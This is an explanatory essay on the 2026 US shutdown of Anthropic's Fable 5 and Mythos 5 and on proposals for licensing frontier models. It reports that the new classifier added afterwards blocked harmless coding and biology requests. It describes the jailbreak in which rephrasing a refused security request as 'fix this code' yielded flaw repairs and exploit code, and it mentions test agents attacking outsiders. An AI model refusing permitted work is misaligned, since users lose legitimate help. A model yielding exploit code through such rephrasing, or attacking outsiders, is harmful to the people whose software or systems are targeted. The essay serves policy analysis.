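In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. It was the first time the government had done this to a developer. It had no licensing law, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the shipment of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The controls lasted 18 days.

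### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release. Another source close to Anthropic told Axios only that officials had not objected.

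Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which officials cited a "national security threat", without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but Anthropic kept them running.

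Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m., Fable was unavailable to all users.

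The ban did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot. The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The only sure way to comply was to switch both models off worldwide. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

The order was poorly matched to the reported danger. It restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as easily. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted, although the Amazon report concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a post by the blogger Zvi, points out that leaving Mythos 5 alone would at least have let the Glasswing partners continue their defensive work. The post also cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had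 intended to force a complete takedown.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, can use to tell a single company privately that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

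The letter cited two legal provisions. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The second lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking skill gave that concern some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreign person in every country.

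If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, American law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

However, a Fable user receives no technology in the usual sense. The user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The rule on transfers within the United States also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the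 source code from it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But distillation is slow and imperfect, much like reconstructing source code, which the regulations tolerate. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, and perhaps a wider ban if Anthropic's filters did not work. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help make.

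The government therefore had a stronger case regarding foreign employees who handled the weights than regarding ordinary users. No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

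### What the jailbreak did

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

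Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. That argument works only if the jailbreak was harmless, because even a narrow technique would be a good reason to act if it unlocked one very dangerous capability.

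The best public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

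Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a repair also reveals where the flaw was, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in somebody else's software. A script that checks whether a flaw is fixed may also have to try to exploit it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate an attack (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

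Moussouris was not neutral. Anthropic had asked her to read the report, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. Still, about two days after she published her description of the experiment, Zvi had seen nobody dispute it. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but the letter is weaker evidence than that many signatures would normally be, because by her account the colleagues who signed with her had not read the report.

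Anthropic later tested whether less capable models could find the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several could, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show what the technique could do with harder targets. Known and planted flaws are easy to check, but finding them does not require the skill that made Mythos worrying. Zvi proposes a more conclusive experiment. Testers would take real, unrepaired software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People not told where the flaw was would then try to exploit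 it, some using Fable with the Amazon technique and others using the weaker models. If those with Fable did no better, Anthropic would be right about the technique. Neither side has published a result like this.

Anthropic's own rules suggest a real but small failure. In a more detailed account of its safeguards, Anthropic lists repairing simple or known flaws as a benign use that Fable should allow. It wants Fable to refuse to automate exploit writing or to find flaws that no other widely available model can find. Most of what Amazon obtained was therefore acceptable, but the exploit code arguably was not.

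CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, although strong safeguards can still have one serious hole. The public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in reporting it favourably. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, though CAISI published its tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

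The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was, since the government has released nothing to support the description of a cyber weapon. It also favors Sacks's claim that Anthropic turned down a request to withdraw Fable before the order, because *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted such requests. It remains unclear how much officials had told him by then.

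### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

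The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and that the answers it misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not Fable's resistance to jailbreaks in general. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block additional harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained about new restrictions on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that attackers can switch to other models, while most defenders will never qualify for Mythos and must use Opus 4.8 for the blocked work.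 Anthropic has not published how many additional harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the benefit of stopping a technique that, by Anthropic's own account, was no use to attackers.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to:

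- give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing;
- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

The second and third promises also cover other models. Early access is the most useful of the three for a regulator, because officials could find a weakness like Amazon's before millions of people depended on the model. But it would not guarantee a different result, since the government had already taken part in testing Fable's safeguards before 9 June.

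### Scoring a jailbreak

After the return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a level. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

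If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, scoring stops at CJS-0. The table applies the draft to the Amazon finding. Neither side has published a full scoring, so the entries are estimates based on what each has said.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker models did the same | High, because it makes a cyber weapon usable |
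| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Low, because it found only a few simple flaws | Medium or high, because an attacker could submit any code |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little work an attack takes | Low, because people had to do several steps by hand | High, if the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique | High, because the prompt is three ordinary words | High, for the same reason |
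| Result | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The scale would have narrowed the argument, though not ended it. Nearly everything depends on capability gain, so officials and Anthropic could have spent Friday testing for that instead of arguing over whether the word "jailbreak" applied.

The draft does not distinguish a technique that scores zero because it gives attackers no advantage from one that scores zero because researchers tried it only on easy targets. Before accepting a zero, a regulator should require a test on hard targets like the one Zvi proposed. The score also depends on which other tools are available, a problem with all marginal-risk standards. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that found Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool or model could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero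 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic proposes to start emergency repairs immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. A regulator would still have to decide which severity level justifies taking a model offline. A CJS-4 jailbreak might justify doing so within hours. For a CJS-2 jailbreak, the regulator could leave the model running and set a deadline for the repair.

### The order as a revocation procedure

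Anthropic had never needed permission to operate the models, so strictly speaking Lutnick had none to revoke. But the effect was a suspension, so it is fair to ask how well the process would have served a licensing authority.

| Element | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice | Hours of talks on Friday morning, by an official's account; a 90-minute deadline, by Anthropic's |
| Stated standard | An unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no threshold for a model's skill or a jailbreak's severity |
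| Evidence | No technical details in the letter; Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
| Chance to correct | A request to fix or withdraw the model, within hours |
| Appeal | No hearing or appeal in the terms of return; the customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling |
| Criteria for restoration | None published |

The short notice is the easiest part to defend. Ninety minutes is long enough to switch off a hosted model, and an authority that believes attackers are about to get a dangerous tool should not have to wait for a hearing. But ninety minutes is far too short to train and test a classifier, which took Anthropic and the government about two weeks, so on Friday afternoon Anthropic could only withdraw Fable or refuse. Zvi thought the government's case was nonsense, but still said Anthropic should have withdrawn the model first and argued afterwards, because a later request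 might be justified. That is good advice for developers, provided the government then has to explain itself within days.

Lutnick did not have to explain his order. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent him 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to restore access. A sound order would have answered most of these questions on the day it was issued. Even an emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act would have to describe the danger, any possible fix and the conditions for lifting the order.

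Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the order the formal review they would give a licence application, and said the law did not require them to. Skipping that review saved time on 12 June, but the government could have done it during the following week, while the models were offline.

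The process for restoring access was better than the one for suspending it. Trusted defenders regained Mythos 5 first, and Fable 5 returned after CAISI had tested a specific repair. Eighteen days is also quick compared with the FRONTIER Act's timetable, under which a developer might wait six weeks just to reach a court. But the two sides negotiated these steps as they went, so another developer could not use them to predict what it would have to do.

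Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the lawyers who had represented Legion LegalTech, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks of Fable 5, most of them minor, but it cannot know how serious one would have to be for the government to shut the model down again.

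## Legal limits and the risk of arbitrary decisions

Many critics see Anthropic's uncertainty about another shutdown as a reason not to let officials decide which models may operate. Some of their objections apply to any licensing law, however well Congress drafts it, but others apply mainly to what American officials did in 2026 without such a law.

### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. A developer could therefore argue that it needs no more permission to release a language model than a publisher needs to release a book. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. Two federal courts sided with him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. EFF, a digital rights group that fought those rules, argues that restrictions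 on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns.

Mark and Scher think this reasoning protects only part of a model. The appeals court did not extend it to object code, which instructs machines rather than people. Mark and Scher put weights in the same category, since no engineer discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and to treat a model's output as the speech of the person using it. None of this is settled, because the appeals court's opinion never became binding precedent and the Supreme Court has not ruled on model outputs.

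Even if a court treated a model as speech, a licence could be lawful. American courts are most reluctant to allow a classic prior restraint, an order that forbids a particular publication in advance. The government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and it failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. A licensing scheme is an administrative prior restraint, which courts will accept if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, gives applicants access to a court, and makes the government justify any refusal. A scheme that applies regardless of the speech's content needs fewer of these safeguards, although the Supreme Court still expects clear standards.

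A test of whether Heron, the invented model from earlier, breaks out of a closed network would not depend on content, because it concerns what the model does. A test of whether it explains how to make a pathogen concerns what it writes, so the regulator might have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a rule about biological weapons could pass. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. But they expect some judges to find the risk of loss of control too speculative to justify a rule.

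A developer should normally have to show that a new model is safe. But if a court treated a test as a restriction on content, the regulator would have to justify refusing permission, and an inconclusive result would favour the developer. Congress could limit this problem by requiring the regulator to base most refusals on the model's conduct and the developer's security, and by allowing tests of content only for a short list of weapons.

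### Whether Congress has given permission

Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher are certain that licensing frontier models would qualify. They doubt that the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports from AI developers, could provide that authorisation, because the law exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

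In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine (Venable, *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026), and Del Terzo considers its future far from settled (*Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, 2026). Export controls may be easier to defend in court than tariffs. Cremean (2025) argues that courts will uphold decisions under the export-control statute. But Moloney points out that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, which exposes the Commerce Department's broad use of "national security" to challenge (*BIS Meets Loper Bright*, 2025).

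Congress could answer the objection to officials acting alone by passing a law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the law should create both a body to evaluate models and a narrow power to act on its findings. Without that power, officials would resort to unsuitable emergency tools. They also need a credible evaluator, or they could use the power on the basis of claims that nobody had checked.

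A new agency would then have to write its rules. The White House can take 90 days to review a draft rule, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the drafting. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a rule could be two models out of date when it took effect.

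Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures. That would give up a useful protection, because public comment lets small companies and outside researchers object before a rule binds anyone. Congress could instead let urgent technical thresholds take effect at once, and require the agency to take comments and reconsider the thresholds within a few months.

### Licensing without a licensing law

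The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wants Congress to regulate frontier models and perhaps give the president a temporary power to restrict them. The libertarian Cato Institute distrusts approval systems in general. Both say the United States already has an approval system. In a Cato commentary, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls it a "licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA, which he also criticizes, must decide on technical grounds and under rules that Congress wrote.

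The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told Mitchell that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", and cited the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409. That describes the order correctly, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview of GPT-5.6 "bad news" when he announced it and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

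The public evidence for de facto licensing is mainly one order and one request, both in June. It shows that officials can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that they decide on every release. The difference may not matter much to a developer, because it can't know beforehand whether its next model will attract officials' attention.

The Center for American Progress gives examples of how a president could abuse such a system. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. Cato worries more about what models write, and warns that any administration could punish a developer whose model it considered "too woke" and call it a safety decision. Neither organisation has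 evidence that officials have abused decisions about a model's release in these ways, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Critics suspect the government's motives partly because it was already fighting Anthropic in court. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. OpenAI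 made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement.

Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding that the dispute was about contract terms, not Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing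 because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which Lin thought did not describe a company enforcing its contract. The other law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the appeals court held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's reasons. If a licensing law let officials act on equally loose grounds, judges would have little to enforce, and officials could even treat a safeguard as an offence.

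The designation concerned what the military buys, so it does not prove that the June order was retaliation. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to delay a model, even though OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon, which suggests that they had real security concerns. But Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skill. Michael, the Pentagon official who now threatens further controls, had previously called Anthropic's chief executive a liar. Without written reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

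The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that testing should stay voluntary, because officials who can block a model could demand political concessions in return for approval. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5, and officials still used export controls to take it offline. They could do that again without a licensing law, and passing one would help only if it also limited their use of existing powers such as export controls.

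### Capture and small developers

An agency is captured when it serves the companies it regulates. Large AI developers employ many of the people an agency would want to hire, and they can afford to send staff to every meeting about its rules. They also benefit from rules that are expensive to follow.

Rasser replies that the government is more exposed to capture without an agency. In June, Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings to the treasury secretary, and officials acted on them without publishing any independent check. Amazon, which Rasser calls a competitor of Anthropic, is also its investor and supplier. He is right that access to a cabinet member should not decide whether a model stays online. But he goes too far in saying that an agency would always carry less risk of capture, because a permanent agency gives companies a lasting target for lobbying. His safeguards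 would help: fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and the industry, several competing evaluators, and a date on which the agency expires unless Congress renews it.

He would also fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, which could ease the burden on small developers if the agency paid for their tests. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the most limited kind of audit would cost up to $600,000. That is 0.06% of a $1 billion annual budget, but 6% of a $10 million one. Public funding would let the regulator examine a small company's dangerous model, which an exemption would miss, without making the company pay for the audit.

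### Staff, computing power and speed

According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, while its British counterpart spends about ten times as much. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said the administration had hired none of the experts it needed and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system". CAISI has still completed more than 40 evaluations, so the government would have some experience to build on.

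If each full review took six people one month, CAISI's whole staff could complete about 60 a year, with nobody left to investigate incidents or retest changed models. Sixty reviews might cover new American frontier models, but not every substantial modification. Rasser cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped centre, which is small compared with what developers spend. Skilled staff would be harder to find than money, and he suggests higher pay and loans of experts from the National Security Agency and national laboratories. More money would not guarantee competence. The better-funded British institute took three days to notice its own test agents attacking outsiders in July.

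Rasser proposes a 30-day review before release and a 72-hour review in emergencies. He would use the emergency review only to check one specific claim against results the agency already had. Three days is too short to evaluate a model from scratch. In June, an emergency review could have included the comparison with weaker models that Anthropic later ran itself, though perhaps not a test on harder targets. The 30-day review would work only if developers handed over a nearly finished model.

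### Losing ground to other countries

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Voluntary review has a similar weakness. A source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that voluntary review depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not need.

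A delay of fixed length would reduce the American lead less than this suggests. If American models were eight months ahead and every release waited an extra 30 days, the lead in models available to customers would shrink to seven months. It would not shrink further with each new model, because developers could keep training the next one during the review. The lead would shrink much more if reviews had no deadline, or if the regulator also held up training.

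Rasser, who works at a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness, thinks unpredictable shutdowns do more damage than scheduled reviews. Customers can plan for a month's delay, but not for losing a model worldwide on a Friday evening. He also expects official approval to attract foreign buyers, just as a common security standard helped cloud companies sell to American agencies. This is less certain because a foreign government may not trust an American approval that American politicians can withdraw. He suggests that allies begin by recognising one another's security evaluations, so developers do not have to repeat the same tests in every country.

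China is also a poor example of a country without such rules, because it requires chatbots to go through a filing procedure before public launch. The objection is strongest for downloadable models, which an American law could not keep from people in other countries or from criminals in the United States.

### The price of each safeguard

The protections that critics and supporters propose answer different objections, and some make a regulator slower or force it to reveal more.

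| Safeguard | Objection it answers | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Unlawful prior restraint; favouritism | Months to write, but none when deciding | Attackers and developers learn what officials look for |
| Written reasons | Political abuse | Hours for a summary, weeks for a full account | Details may reveal a jailbreak |
| Time limits | Slow regulators; lost ground abroad | None, but testing may be unfinished | None |
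| Independent technical findings | Capture; weak expertise | Days for one claim, about a month for a model | More people see the developer's secrets |
| Court review | Unlawful prior restraint; abuse | None if the order takes effect first | Judges and lawyers may need classified evidence |
| Notice to Congress | Political abuse | Almost none | Some risk of leaks |
| One exclusive legal route | Use of unsuitable laws | Officials must wait for Congress if a danger falls outside it | None |

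The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the criteria cover which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a developer gets, and how the developer can appeal. The test questions could stay secret, as De Mooy recommended.

Written reasons protect a developer only if officials produce them early. Seventeen former national security officials, supporting Anthropic in its Pentagon case, pointed out that Hegseth signed his formal determination four days after announcing the decision. They called "conclusion first and justification later" a hallmark of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Rasser would allow 30 days for the full written account of an emergency order. Under that rule, the account of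 June's controls would have been due after the government had lifted them. A better rule would require officials to issue a short statement of the facts with the order, putting any dangerous details in a classified annex, and to provide the full account within about two weeks.

Courts can review those reasons, but may not do so closely. In the Pentagon case, the Washington appeals court accepted that the government could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards, because the government had a legitimate need to move quickly. The court also accepted the Pentagon's preference for ending its use of Claude entirely rather than examining each use separately. A licensing law should therefore tell judges what to look for, such as a finding by technical staff that the model exceeds a published threshold.

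Notifying Congress is easy but does little unless Congress responds. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to override an order. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can do this only by passing a measure that the president may veto, so an override would rarely succeed against the administration that issued the order.

The FRONTIER Act would make its own process the only one officials could use for imminent catastrophic risks. They could not avoid its deadlines by returning to export controls, except perhaps by citing another danger. The Center for American Progress would instead require disclosure and court review for any order restricting a model, whatever law officials used. Officials could still respond to dangers Congress had not foreseen, but they would gain nothing by choosing a law with weaker safeguards.
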